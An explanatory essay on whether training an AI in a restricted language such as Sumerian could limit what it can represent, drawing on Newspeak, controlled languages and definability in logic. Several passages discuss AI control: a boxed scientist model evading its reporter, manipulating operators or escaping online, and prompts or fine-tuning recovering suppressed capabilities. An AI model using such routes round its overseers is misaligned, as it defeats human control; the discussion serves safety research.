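# Whether deliberately restricted training languages can constrain what an AI system can represent

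## What it would mean to limit an AI through its training language

A language model learns most of what it can do from text, and the people who build it choose that text. Some writers on AI safety have proposed training models in a language that few people read, or in one that lacks words for dangerous subjects, to reduce the harm the finished system can do. The idea resembles Newspeak, the cut-down English that the regime in George Orwell's *1984* imposes to narrow its citizens' thought. Whether it could work depends on what a language contributes to a system that learns from it.

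### The Sumerian proposal

The most explicit version of this idea is Alexandre Variengien's *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2024. It proposes a scientific AI that could design medicines but could not use the same abilities for anything else, such as making bioweapons or manipulating people. Developers would translate a large scientific corpus into Sumerian, a language of ancient Mesopotamia, train the "scientist" only on that translation, and keep it in a secure environment. They would also train a weaker model, the "reporter", to translate Sumerian passages into English only if they concern medical research. Human operators would interact with the scientist only through the reporter.

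Sumerian died out some 4,000 years ago, probably fewer than a thousand experts read it fluently, and it has no known relatives, so a leak would be easy to spot. To manipulate its operators, the scientist would first have to get a message past the reporter. If the scientist escaped onto the internet, it would struggle to persuade anyone, and any Sumerian outside the study of ancient texts would look suspicious. A small project had already trained a model to translate from Sumerian with reasonable quality, and Variengien took this as a sign that translating into Sumerian was feasible. He did not vouch for the scheme as it stood, since the research on Sumerian had taken only about two hours, and he thought Latin or an invented language might serve as well. He argued more broadly that developers control training and can use it to withhold the abilities society is least able to withstand.

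Readers pointed out gaps in Sumerian's vocabulary. It has no word for paracetamol, and one reader expected medical terminology in general to be extremely hard to translate. Experts could coin new words, but somebody asked why they shouldn't then use a fully constructed language such as Lojban. A more serious objection concerned oversight. Many models now write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. If the steps are in Sumerian, operators see them only through a lossy translation, so the reader who raised this objection thought plain English would be better for any model that does most of its reasoning in writing. Someone replying conceded the drawback and suggested a slightly smarter reporter that could answer questions about the reasoning. But making the reporter smarter would weaken the case for its safety, which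 rested on how little it could do.

Other objections concerned skills that need no human language. A model can do mathematics in notation alone. It can put harmful side effects into genuine medical research instructions. One reader wrote that a model that becomes superhuman at physics is very dangerous even if it never learns to read a human language.

Both the proposal and these objections assume the scientist's abilities. Hardly any of the corpus could be original Sumerian. Cole Simmons, who has been training a model on cuneiform texts, puts one standard collection at about 2.5 million words across several languages, while developers train leading models on trillions. Nearly everything the scientist read would be modern science translated into Sumerian, with new words coined where Sumerian had none, so the chemistry would be the same under different names. If the scheme worked, it would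 work mainly by isolating the model from people. A stronger claim is that a language without certain words would keep certain concepts from forming in the model at all. The essay *Does newspeak actually decrease intellectual capacity?* makes the same distinction about Orwell's Newspeak, between making an idea harder to communicate and reducing the capacity to think it.

### Capability control

Both ideas are forms of capability control, which means making an AI safer by limiting what it can do. EA Forum's *Capability control method* contrasts this with motivation selection, which tries to shape what the AI wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main methods in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them as boxing (reducing contact with the outside world), incentives, tripwires (hidden tests that trigger a shutdown) and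 stunting (limiting the system's faculties or its information). Variengien's reporter is part of a box. A language that stopped concepts from forming would be a means of stunting. *Superintelligence 13* warns that, even with stunting, a strong AI may infer much from little apparent information.

In the discussion under the summary, one reader proposed an AI with a list of taboo subjects, including weapons, genetics, chip design and structured programming languages, and a censor that would check every input so that the system never received any code. Another doubted that the ban on programming could hold, because analysing structure is probably integral to general intelligence. A further comment acknowledged that the system could develop a programming language from scratch, and suggested that the censor delete that too.

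Still, there is a good reason to act during training. Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes how easily adversaries get around this with cleverly built prompts or a little extra training. These attacks recover a capability that is still in the model, so they would have nothing to recover if the model had never acquired it.

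### How a language model learns from text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which Poleg, in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, describes as syllable-sized chunks. A common word is often one token and a rare word several. For example, the software that splits Simmons's texts into tokens divides *lugal*, Sumerian for "king", into two. Removing a word from the training text may therefore not stop a model from writing it. A model trained without the word "magnet" may still have pieces such as "mag" and "net" from other words, and could in principle join them. In *the big learning set for big world helpers*, stur86 considers a stricter arrangement, in which the training set is limited to 1,000 common words and the model uses whole words as its units instead of tokens. The appeal was a smaller model rather than a safer one, but such a model could not write a word outside its list.

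In the first and longest stage of training the model predicts, over and over, the next token in a text. Given "He is the", it assigns a probability to every token it has, "king" among them. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix how it computes, so that whichever token really came next gets a higher probability. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the usual formula for the last step of the prediction:

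P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x) · unemb(y))

Here x is the text so far and y is a candidate for the next token. The model turns the text into a list of numbers, emb(x), and each candidate has its own list, unemb(y). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well they match, and the softmax function converts the scores of all candidates into probabilities that sum to one. If "magnet" is a single token, removing it takes away one possible y and one token that can occur in x. The dispute over restricted languages is about what else emb(x) may contain, which the formula does not specify.

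Before producing emb(x), the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the model's internal activations. A representation is a pattern in them that stands for some feature of the subject and that the model can use, whether or not any word names that feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar definition by Harding, who requires that the pattern carry information about a property, that the system use this information for its task, and that the pattern could in principle be wrong. The paper drops the last requirement. None of these conditions requires a word for the property. In *Position*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that machines and people have differing concepts, and they want to coin new words for the concepts that people lack.

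Researchers look for representations with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Suppose a model reads a thousand short scenes, half of them with a magnet hidden under the table. A researcher records the activations h for each scene, fits a simple rule Wh + b to some of the scenes, and tests whether the rule can tell which of the remaining scenes contain a magnet. If the rule does much better than chance, the activations carry that information in a readable form. To show that the model uses this information, the researcher must also alter the activations and see whether the model's predictions change to match.

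A probe can fail to find information that a model does represent. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for white stones against black ones scored only 62–75%, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% on the same model. The model's activations represented the board by player instead of by colour.

Information can also enter in two ways after the main training, and either can bring back a word that the developers removed. Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller set of data, such as a few hundred sentences about magnets. In-context information is in the prompt and does not change the weights. For example, a user might write that a "blick" is a stone that pulls iron, and ask what happens to nails near a blick.

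### Representing, expressing and acting

The claim that a language would "limit" a model can mean that the model could not represent something, express it, or act on it. A model can represent much more than it can express in its output.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more factual knowledge models encode than their outputs show, using about 1,700 questions such as who wrote a given book. The study paired correct answers with incorrect ones and calculated how often the correct answer scored higher. It scored the answers once from the model's output probabilities and once with a probe on its activations. Across three small open models from 2024, the probe's result was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not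 produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe had the benefit of training on labelled examples, so the size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Larger models have a gap too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly, or 11–12% when they can reason first.

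*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) is about a narrower failure, in which a model cannot retrieve a particular word, much as a person has a word on the tip of the tongue. A restricted language would not contain the word at all, but the model could still express its meaning using several available words.

A model's actions can also differ from what it represents and what it says. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models move through grid worlds described in text, and found that the models often represented the state of the task more reliably than their behaviour reflected. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out the correct algorithm for a problem but cannot carry it out. In these cases a model does less than it represents or says. The worrying case for safety is the opposite, in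 which a model does more than it represents or says. For example, a model that controls a robot might learn to keep steel tools away from a certain grey block without having a term for magnetism.

Where a restriction is applied determines which of these abilities it can affect. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, forbids words by instructing the model in the prompt, by blocking the words' tokens while the model writes, and by suppressing the matching concepts in its activations. Only the last method targets representation. The Sumerian scheme restricts only what an AI expresses to people.

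### Removing words and removing information

Restrictions on the training text also differ in what they remove. Word restriction removes or replaces words but keeps the information in the text. Content restriction removes the information about a subject, however it is worded.

Suppose a training corpus never uses the word "magnet" or related words but still describes what magnets do. In it, iron filings on a sheet of paper gather into curved lines when someone holds a certain dark stone underneath, a needle stroked with the stone turns to point north, and copper does not respond. A model trained on this corpus could predict many passages better by keeping track of some property of the stone. If the censors removed these descriptions too, the model would have at most hints from related subjects they had missed, such as electric motors.

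Adding a model trained on ordinary text makes the comparison an experiment. The corpus with the filings differs from ordinary text only in lacking the word, so any difference between the models trained on them is the effect of the word. Removing the filings as well then shows the effect of the information. An experimenter who compares ordinary text only with the corpus that lacks both cannot separate the two effects.

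Real filters blur this distinction. A rule that deletes every document containing "magnet" removes the word along with any descriptions of iron filings in those documents. Filters can also miss material they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up basic French from scraps quoted in English documents. Their own filter, which made medicine far harder for a model to learn, comes in two versions. One replaces medical tokens with a placeholder. The other leaves them in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, and Rathi and Radford caution that a model might then still form representations of what it reads.

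### What would count as evidence

The strong claim is that restricting the words in a model's training data is enough to limit what it can represent. If so, a model trained on the corpus with the filings, but without the word "magnetism", would fail to represent magnetism.

To support the claim that a restricted training language prevents a model from representing a property, an experimenter would need models of equal size whose training data contain the same information and differ only in wording. Probes for the property would have to succeed on the ordinary model but fail on the restricted one at every layer and under several definitions of the property. The restricted model should also do badly at tasks that require the property but not its name, such as predicting which of five objects will turn a compass needle. Defining the property in the prompt should help it little, and fine-tuning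 it on the missing word should take about as much data as teaching the subject from scratch.

If a probe found the property in the restricted model, and changing those activations changed the model's predictions about the filings, that would be strong evidence against the claim. It would also be strong evidence if the model made correct predictions about an object that the training text never described, wrote a passage about "the stone that pulls iron", or used a new word properly after one or two examples.

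Results may well fall in between. A model might form the concept late or use it unreliably, which would support the weaker claim that wording affects how easily a model learns something. Such a delay could have some value for safety, but it would not limit what the model can represent.

Two other effects can be mistaken for a limit imposed by the training language. Text rewritten in a restricted vocabulary tends to get longer and vaguer, and a model trained on it may be worse at everything, so the experimenter has to show a loss specific to the targeted concept, such as magnetism. A small model may also miss a concept that a larger one would form from the same text, so its failure is weak evidence about the largest systems.

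## Languages designed to restrict or reshape thought

Long before language models, people designed languages that they hoped would improve or narrow their users' thinking. None of these designers had the control that an AI developer has over a model's training text. Everyone who learned an invented language also spoke an ordinary one and kept its concepts. The history of these languages is therefore better evidence about what people do when a language lacks a word for something than about whether they could form the idea without one.

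### Wilkins and Leibniz

In 1668 John Wilkins, an English clergyman and one of the first secretaries of the Royal Society, published *An Essay Towards a Real Character, and a Philosophical Language*. He wanted to give scholars a common language to replace Latin, and he hoped that exact definitions would expose errors that people hid behind impressive phrases. To build the vocabulary, Wilkins and his helpers sorted all things and ideas into forty genera, then divided each genus into "differences" and each difference into species. The letters of each word showed its place in this classification. *Zi* means a beast, *Zit* a predatory beast of the dog kind, and *Zitα* a dog. A reader who knew the classification could work out roughly what an unfamiliar word meant from its letters.

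The naturalist John Ray drew up the tables of plants. According to the historian of botany William Stearn, quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *John Ray* (2019), the scheme required Ray to divide the herbaceous plants into three groups of nearly equal size, divide these again into nine, and arrange the species in pairs. Plants do not fall into equal groups, and Robert Morison, the professor of botany at Oxford, attacked the result as artificial.

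The tables would also have gone out of date quickly. *The Life and Work of John Ray* reports that botanists had recorded 1,050 species of English plants by 1670, about 1,300 by 1690 and 1,600 by 1696. Wilkins's language, unlike an ordinary one, can name a newly found plant only if the table has a vacant place for it. If botanists later decide that the plant belongs to a different group, its old name misclassifies it, and moving a whole group changes the name of every plant in it. The words were also easy to confuse, because related things had nearly identical names. In his own book Wilkins wrote *Gαde*, barley, where he apparently meant *Gαpe*, a tulip.

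Ray himself soon moved beyond the tables, and after Morison's attack he began to classify plants by his own methods. He introduced the distinction between plants whose seedlings have one first leaf and those with two, and in 1686 he defined a species as all the plants that spring from the seed of the same plant, however much they vary. But Ray worked in English and Latin, so his case cannot show what would have happened to a botanist who knew only Wilkins's language. No such botanist existed, because interest in the language faded before many people had learned it.

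The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz admired the *Essay* but wanted a more powerful language. In *The Logic of Leibniz*, Couturat (2012, first published 1901) sets out Leibniz's objections to Wilkins and to George Dalgarno, who had published a similar scheme with seventeen classes in 1661. Leibniz thought both had designed languages mainly for communication between nations, whose words were conventional labels. He proposed to analyse every concept into simple ones, give each simple concept a sign, and write every other concept as a combination of those signs. In a letter from about 1680 that Couturat quotes, he imagined a script in which people could "calculate in every sort of matter", as they do in algebra.

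In one version the signs were numbers. Suppose *animal* has the number 2 and *rational* the number 3. A human being, whom philosophers then defined as a rational animal, gets the product:

human = rational × animal = 3 × 2 = 6

To check whether all humans are animals, one divides the number for *human*, 6, by the number for *animal*, 2. There is no remainder, so all humans are animals. The method works only if the prime numbers stand for concepts that have no parts. If *animal* turns out to combine two simpler concepts, such as *living* and *sentient*, it needs a new number that is the product of two primes. Somebody then has to recalculate the number for every concept that contains *animal*, which would change a large part of the dictionary.

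René Descartes had seen the difficulty in 1629. He wrote in a letter that such a language was possible in principle but "depends on the true philosophy", since its designer would need the correct analysis of the world before choosing the words. Leibniz later replied, in a note on his copy of the letter, that the language needed only the first principles of the sciences and would improve as the sciences did. But such a language is hard to improve, as the numbers show. Leibniz also planned an encyclopedia that would define all the basic terms, and at one stage a society of scholars to write it. Couturat traces this plan through Leibniz's life to its "final failure". According to Eco, in *The Problem of the Primitives*, Leibniz came to believe that nobody could draw up the alphabet of simple thoughts. He settled for assuming he had the numbers and using them to prove rules of logic, which hold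 whatever the numbers stand for.

Wilkins and Leibniz wanted their languages to help people reason, and any limit on thought would have been a side effect. Words in these languages were meant to describe what they named, so a mistaken description would make the word itself wrong. Ordinary words do not have to describe what they name, so people can keep using them when ideas about the thing change. For example, "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after learning that atoms can be split.

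### Basic English

A controlled language is a version of a natural language with a deliberately restricted vocabulary or grammar. In 1930 the English writer Charles Kay Ogden published Basic English, which has 850 root words. He meant it as a common means of communication in politics, business and science. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, counts it as the first controlled version of English to become widely known.

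Ogden cut verbs the most. He kept eighteen, including *put*, *take*, *give*, *get* and *make*, which users combine with prepositions and nouns to replace the rest. They write *put in* for "insert" and *give a move* for the verb "move". Basic English depends throughout on circumlocution, the use of several available words in place of a missing one. For example, the list omits "magnet" but includes *stone*, *attraction* and *iron*, so a writer can describe a magnet as a stone that has an attraction for iron.

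People have written textbooks, novels and large parts of the Bible in Basic English, and Kuhn judges that it can deal with any topic in prose that flows naturally. But idioms replace some of the missing words. In one of Kuhn's sample sentences, society women "got their hats off" and a cameraman "did not get off the ship". *Get* and *off* mean "remove" in the first phrase and "disembark" in the second. A learner has to know both meanings, although neither adds a word to the list. Writers have also relaxed the list. Simple English Wikipedia is nominally written in Basic English, but Kuhn finds its language much less restricted.

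Ogden chose the 850 words of Basic English to cover as much as possible, and they did not keep any subject out of the language. George Orwell imagined how a designer would choose words to exclude a subject. He had promoted Basic English between 1942 and 1944 but later rejected it, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

### Newspeak

Orwell describes the language of his fictional regime in an appendix to *1984*. The regime expects Newspeak to replace ordinary English, or "Oldspeak", by about 2050, and intends it "to make all other modes of thought impossible". It has three vocabularies:

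- The A vocabulary is for daily life. It has words such as *dog*, *run* and *house*, each with one rigid meaning.
- The B vocabulary is political and consists of compounds such as *goodthink* (orthodoxy) and *joycamp* (forced-labour camp).
- The C vocabulary holds technical terms, in separate lists for each speciality. A technician knows the words on his own list and few of the others, and there is no word for science in general.

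The regime Orwell describes deletes some words and removes particular senses from others. People can still say that a dog is *free* from lice, but they can't call a person politically *free*. The regime also replaces precise words with broad ones, so that *crimethink* becomes a single term of condemnation for every idea connected with liberty and equality. The political words are short and easy to pronounce because the regime wants people to produce the correct opinion before they have time to think.

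Orwell's central claim is that once people have forgotten Oldspeak, a heretical thought should be "literally unthinkable, at least so far as thought is dependent on words". Orwell takes no position in the appendix on how far thought depends on words, which experiments on human cognition have to answer.

Orwell also allows several exceptions. A speaker of Newspeak can say that Big Brother is *ungood* but could not defend this opinion, because Newspeak lacks the words for an argument. Heretical ideas can survive, but only in "a vague wordless form". The sentence "All mans are equal" is grammatical and means that all people are the same size, though people who remember Oldspeak can still read the political meaning into it. Orwell expects that reading to disappear within a couple of generations.

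Orwell's claim that Newspeak speakers could call Big Brother *ungood* but could not argue for it is weaker than it looks. The A vocabulary describes physical things and actions, including eating and working, so a speaker could say that the workers have no bread, that Party men took it, and that this is *ungood*. That gives a reason for the opinion without a theory of justice. To prevent it, the regime would have to remove the words for bread and taking, which people need for everyday tasks such as running a kitchen.

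The regime that imposes Newspeak also heavily restricts what people can read. It has already rewritten history, and it is translating Shakespeare, Milton and others into versions that agree with its doctrine and plans to destroy the originals. Orwell explains that the final adoption of Newspeak was set for as late as 2050 mainly to leave time for this work. If heresy did disappear by then, an observer could not tell whether the smaller vocabulary or the loss of the books had caused it.

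Orwell's own comparison shows how easy it is to confuse lacking a word with lacking knowledge. He writes that a person who grew up with Newspeak would know no more about the old meaning of *equal* than someone who had never heard of chess knows about the special meanings of *queen* and *rook*. But the person who has never heard of chess already has both words and lacks information about the game. A friend could supply that information with a board and some pebbles, without using either word.

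### Languages built to change habits of thought

Some real languages were designed with aims closer to Newspeak's, though more benevolent. Their designers started from linguistic relativity, the thesis that the language people speak affects how they think. The strong form of the thesis is that language sets the limits of thought.

The American sociologist James Cooke Brown began work on Loglan in 1955 to test whether language shapes thought. He modelled its grammar on formal logic, so that every sentence would have only one possible structure. If the thesis was right, people who learned Loglan should come to reason differently, perhaps more logically. After a dispute over who controlled the language, some of his followers rebuilt it in the late 1980s with new words and called it Lojban. Kolonin (2020), in *Controlled Language and Baby Turing Test for General Conversational Intelligence*,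 credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with suggesting that people could use Lojban to talk to machines. Kolonin preferred a simpler language of his own, because Lojban is close to a natural language in complexity.

Brown's experiment needed groups of fluent speakers, and Loglan never gained them. It would also have needed controls, because people who volunteer to learn a logical language probably like logic already. An experimenter would have to assign learners at random, teach a second group some other language for the same number of hours, and test both groups before and after. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) notes that constructed languages generally have no native speakers, so even a controlled experiment would study people who had added Loglan to a language they already spoke. Those adults might pick up new habits, but the experiment could not test the strong form of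 the thesis because they would keep any concepts that Loglan had no word for.

The linguist and novelist Suzette Haden Elgin invented Láadan in 1982 because she thought existing languages express women's perceptions poorly. She added words such as *radíidin*, a holiday that is really a burden because of all the work and guests. Elgin predicted that within ten years women would either take up the language or design a better one to replace it. Neither happened. Jeong and colleagues collected 223 pairs of sentences in Láadan and English, compared with about 45,000 for Lojban and 21 million for Esperanto, which gives some idea of how little Láadan has been used.

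Elgin had tested whether people would adopt a language, but she had no comparison group and did not measure how its users thought. Its failure to spread is compatible with almost any view of language and thought. Women may have had no difficulty thinking about such holidays without a word for them, or they may have had no time to learn a new language. The English definition of *radíidin* does show that a speaker can explain the idea in a sentence, as Elgin had to do to teach the word.

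E-Prime is English without any form of the verb "to be". David Bourland, who presented it in 1965, wanted people to write in it because he believed that they use the verb carelessly and mislead themselves with it. Kuhn gives "We do this because it is right" as an example of a sentence that E-Prime rules out. In the approved version, the speakers want to bring their actions closer to their stated ideals. This turns a claim about what is right into one about what the speakers want, which is the kind of change Bourland hoped for. But removing the verb does not force this change, since "We do this because morality requires it" contains no form of "to be" and makes the original claim just as directly.

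Proponents say that E-Prime makes writing clearer. Kuhn rates it no more precise than ordinary English, partly because researchers who process language by computer do not find "to be" one of the hardest verbs to process. He also notes that writers can usually substitute words such as "become" and "exist", and that they can, it seems, always rephrase a text without the verb, though sometimes at greater length. His rating applies to the language itself and does not address whether the effort of rewriting makes some writers reconsider what they mean.

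The Canadian translator Sonja Lang published Toki Pona in 2001. It has around 130 words, the smallest vocabulary of these languages. Lang wanted to simplify her thoughts by breaking complicated ideas into basic ones. A friend is a *jan pona*, literally a good person, and a car is usually a *tomo tawa*, a moving room. *Kiwen* covers stone, metal and other hard things, so someone describing a magnet has to explain which hard things it pulls and why it doesn't pull others.

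Toki Pona's ambiguity mainly affects the listener. A speaker who says *jan pona* knows whether they mean a friend or a virtuous stranger, but the listener has to infer it from the context or ask. A vague sentence is therefore poor evidence that the person who wrote it had a vague thought. The same ambiguity arises for language models, and the large ones that Jeong and colleagues tested were worse at translating out of Toki Pona than into it.

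### Controlled languages at work

The restricted languages that companies and researchers have built for practical use far outnumber those built for experiments on thought. Kuhn's survey covers 100 controlled versions of English. Their designers wanted to help people understand each other, make translation easier, or let computers interpret sentences reliably, not to limit what readers could think. Kuhn leaves Newspeak out of the survey because it is fictional.

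Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery, introduced one of the first controlled languages for technical writing, Caterpillar Fundamental English, in 1971. The company had more than 20,000 publications for readers who spoke over fifty languages, and it hoped to stop translating its service manuals by teaching mechanics the language in thirty lessons. The language had 800 to 1,000 words, each with a single meaning, so *right* could only mean the opposite of *left*. Caterpillar dropped it in 1982, partly because the company could not get its own writers to follow the rules. The replacement had rules that the company could enforce, and the more modest aim of making translation cheaper.

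The aerospace industry introduced Simplified Technical English in 1986 under a different name, and it is still in use. It has about sixty general rules and a dictionary of approved words. Writers may use each word only with its approved meaning and part of speech, and may not string more than three nouns together. They can also add technical names and technical verbs that their work requires, so an engineer who needs the word "magnet" can add it if the dictionary lacks it.

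Attempto Controlled English, which dates from 1996, restricts grammar so that a computer can translate each sentence into formal logic. One of Kuhn's examples is "A customer owns a card that is invalid or that is damaged." In simplified form, the translation is:

∃x ∃y (customer(x) ∧ card(y) ∧ owns(x, y) ∧ (invalid(y) ∨ damaged(y)))

The formula means that there is a customer x and a card y such that x owns y, and y is invalid or damaged. Attempto's rules determine what "or" connects, which a reader of everyday English has to work out.

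Kuhn rates such languages from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Precision is how far a reader or computer can get the meaning from the text alone. Expressiveness is the range of things the language can state, and a language rated 5 can state anything one person can communicate to another. Naturalness is how much the language reads like an ordinary one. Simplicity depends on how many pages an exact and complete description of the language would take, excluding its vocabulary. Ordinary English is at one end of every scale and propositional logic, a very simple formal language, is at the other.

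| Language | Main restriction | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | none | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| E-Prime | no "to be" | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Basic English | 850 root words | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Simplified Technical English | approved words and meanings, some grammar | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| US air traffic phraseology | over 300 fixed sentence patterns | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
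| Attempto Controlled English | grammar that maps onto logic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Syllogisms | a few sentence patterns | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Propositional logic | a formal language | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The languages that mainly restrict vocabulary still score 5 for expressiveness, but those that restrict the kinds of sentence people can build score lower. Syllogisms, such as "Every A is a B" and "Some A is a B", let a writer use any English noun but have no pattern for a relation between two things, such as "The stone pulls the needle". A writer could coin a noun and say "Some stone is a needle-puller", but the logic treats "needle-puller" as a single label, so nothing about needles follows from it. Restricting grammar is therefore a better way to limit what people can state and infer than restricting vocabulary.

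This contrast is partly due to how Kuhn defined the scale. He separates the lower levels by logical features, such as negation, if-then rules and relations between things, so a missing noun could hardly affect the rating. A lower rating also does not always mean that an idea cannot be expressed. Kuhn counts a construction as adding expressiveness if a writer without it would have to reorganise the whole text, and a reorganised text can still make the point.

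In Kuhn's survey, more precise languages tend to be less expressive. The correlation is −0.66, where −1 would mean that the more precise language is always the less expressive one. Simpler languages also tend to be less expressive, with a correlation of −0.82, and every language that Kuhn rates 5 for expressiveness gets a 1 for simplicity. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (2025), however, rates CNL-P, a controlled language for giving instructions to AI models, at 5 for expressiveness and 4 for simplicity. These ratings mean that CNL-P can state whatever English can, yet can be described exactly and completely in ten pages or fewer. That is hard to believe, since nobody has written an exact and complete description of English at any length.

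Kuhn intends the ratings to describe languages and warns against using them to rank quality or usefulness. For example, Simplified Technical English is rated as more precise than ordinary English, but the rating does not measure how many mistakes mechanics make with each. An experimenter would have to give mechanics the same instructions in both versions and count the errors. Even then, the test would measure how well they understand the text, and reading a clearer manual does not limit what a mechanic can think about.

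### What speakers do when words are missing

People who work in a restricted language usually switch to ordinary language when the restricted one can't express what they need to say. US air traffic control has a fixed pattern for warning a pilot about a vehicle beside the runway, and rules for reporting a flock of geese. When no pattern fits, controllers and pilots mix in ordinary English. Their employers accept this because they prefer a nonstandard message to none.

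Speakers under censorship have to disguise what they mean. In the 2000s the Chinese government promoted a "harmonious society", and internet users began to say that a deleted post had been "harmonised". When that word was censored too, many of them wrote "river crab" instead, which sounds almost the same as "harmonious" in Mandarin. English-speaking TikTok users write "unalive" for "kill" or "dead" because they expect the platform to suppress posts that contain the usual words. "Unalive" is formed in the same way as *ungood* in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the regime kept the prefix "un-" to reduce the number of words.

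These substitutes get past a list of banned words because the writer and the reader share knowledge that the list does not remove. Chinese users have referred to the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989 as "May 35th", the date reached by counting past the end of May. Censors can add "May 35th" to the list, and users can then choose another expression. But only readers who already know about the killings will understand the reference, and others may see only a mistaken date.

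## What is lost when words are removed

A definition can replace a missing word for anyone who understands the words in it, unlike a code such as "May 35th". So whether a language becomes less expressive when it loses a word depends largely on whether the remaining words can define the lost one. Logicians have worked out exact conditions for when this is possible in formal languages. The evidence for ordinary languages is rougher, and comes from dictionaries and from people who have tried to write with very few words.

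### Words that a definition can replace

Suppose a language has the words "mother" and "parent", and somebody adds "grandmother", defined as the mother of a parent. "One of Tom's grandmothers is ill" then makes the same claim as "The mother of one of Tom's parents is ill". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out two requirements that logicians traditionally place on such a definition. Conservativeness means that nobody can use the definition to prove anything new in the old vocabulary. Eliminability means that every sentence with the new word has an equivalent without it. If L is the old language and L⁺ is the language with the new word, eliminability requires that:

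for every sentence A of L⁺ there is a sentence B of L such that A ↔ B is provable in L⁺

A community that loses the word "grandmother" can therefore still make every claim about grandmothers, at greater length. Quotation is an exception, since "The word 'grandmother' has eleven letters" becomes false if the definition replaces the word. The requirement that a defined word be replaceable also applies only to whole sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves room for the view that a defined word adds a conceptual resource, even though it adds no new claims.

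Most words did not enter the language through a definition. People learn "magnet" from examples and from hearing others use it. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that some words of this kind can still be defined. His theorem is about theories, which are sets of sentences, in first-order logic, a formal language for naming properties and relations, joining statements with "and", "or" and "not", and making claims about all things or some things. If settling what every other term in a theory applies to also settles what the remaining term applies to, then a formula using only the other terms defines it.

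*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) illustrates the theorem with a theory of height that contains the terms "taller than" and "tallest". Once it is settled who is taller than whom, only one person can be the tallest, so a definition must exist:

∀x (tallest(x) ↔ ¬∃y taller-than(y, x))

A person is the tallest if and only if nobody is taller, but "taller than" cannot be defined using only "tallest". Suppose Ann is taller than Bea, who is taller than Cat. If Bea and Cat trade places, Ann is still the tallest, but "Bea is taller than Cat" becomes false. A formula that uses only "tallest" cannot distinguish these two situations, so it cannot define "taller than". This is Padoa's method for showing that a term cannot be defined. Beth's theorem implies that such a pair of situations exists whenever a term has no first-order definition.

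A removed word may be definable from the remaining words even when the definition isn't obvious. For example, a language for describing a network of one-way streets might have terms for "exactly three streets away" and "exactly four streets away", where a route may repeat streets. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* leaves it as an exercise to define "exactly five streets away" from these. In one solution, y is five streets from x if there is a place u, four streets from x, such that whenever u is three streets from a place, y is four streets from that place. Someone who deleted the term for five because they believed the other two could not replace it would be mistaken.

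### Where definitions run out

Beth's theorem doesn't help if the rest of the theory doesn't fix the term. Van Benthem (2026) says in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that this is the usual situation in science. Scientists use theoretical terms, such as "magnetic field", for things they cannot observe directly, and the observable facts seldom determine exactly what these terms apply to. For example, two descriptions of a magnetic field might agree about every compass needle and iron filing but differ about a region where nobody has put either. Philosophers in the early twentieth century hoped to translate theoretical sentences into observational ones, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this proved difficult, if not impossible.

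Removing the name of a theoretical property need not remove what the theory implies about observations. A method that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey replaces the name with "there is some property such that". A theory of magnets might become "There is some property such that any stone with it pulls iron, and any needle stroked with such a stone comes to point north." As van Benthem explains, for a theory with finitely many axioms, the resulting sentence captures everything the theory implies about observations. First-order logic cannot express such a sentence, because it has "all" and "some" for things but not for properties. English can, so deleting the word "magnetism" would not prevent anyone from stating the theory.

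Names that people introduce by pointing can be harder to replace with descriptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone looks at a branch and calls the insect on it "Charlie". There may be many other insects on the branch that are too small to see. The speaker's experience determines which insect is Charlie, and the language may have had no description that applied only to that insect.

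Removing grammar can also make a term indefinable. Defining "tallest" requires the phrase "nobody is taller", which contains a quantifier (a word such as "all", "some" or "nobody"). Without quantifiers, a speaker who knows everyone's name could say that Ann is not taller, Bea is not taller, and so on through the group. In a crowd of strangers, the speaker has no names to list and cannot make the claim. Beth's theorem can still hold in a language without quantifiers. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) proves a version of it for a logic that only combines whole statements using "and", "or" and "not". In that logic, neither theories nor definitions have quantifiers, so a theory cannot fix anything that a definition cannot express. The theory of height does have quantifiers, so it can fix "tallest" even when a definition without them cannot express it.

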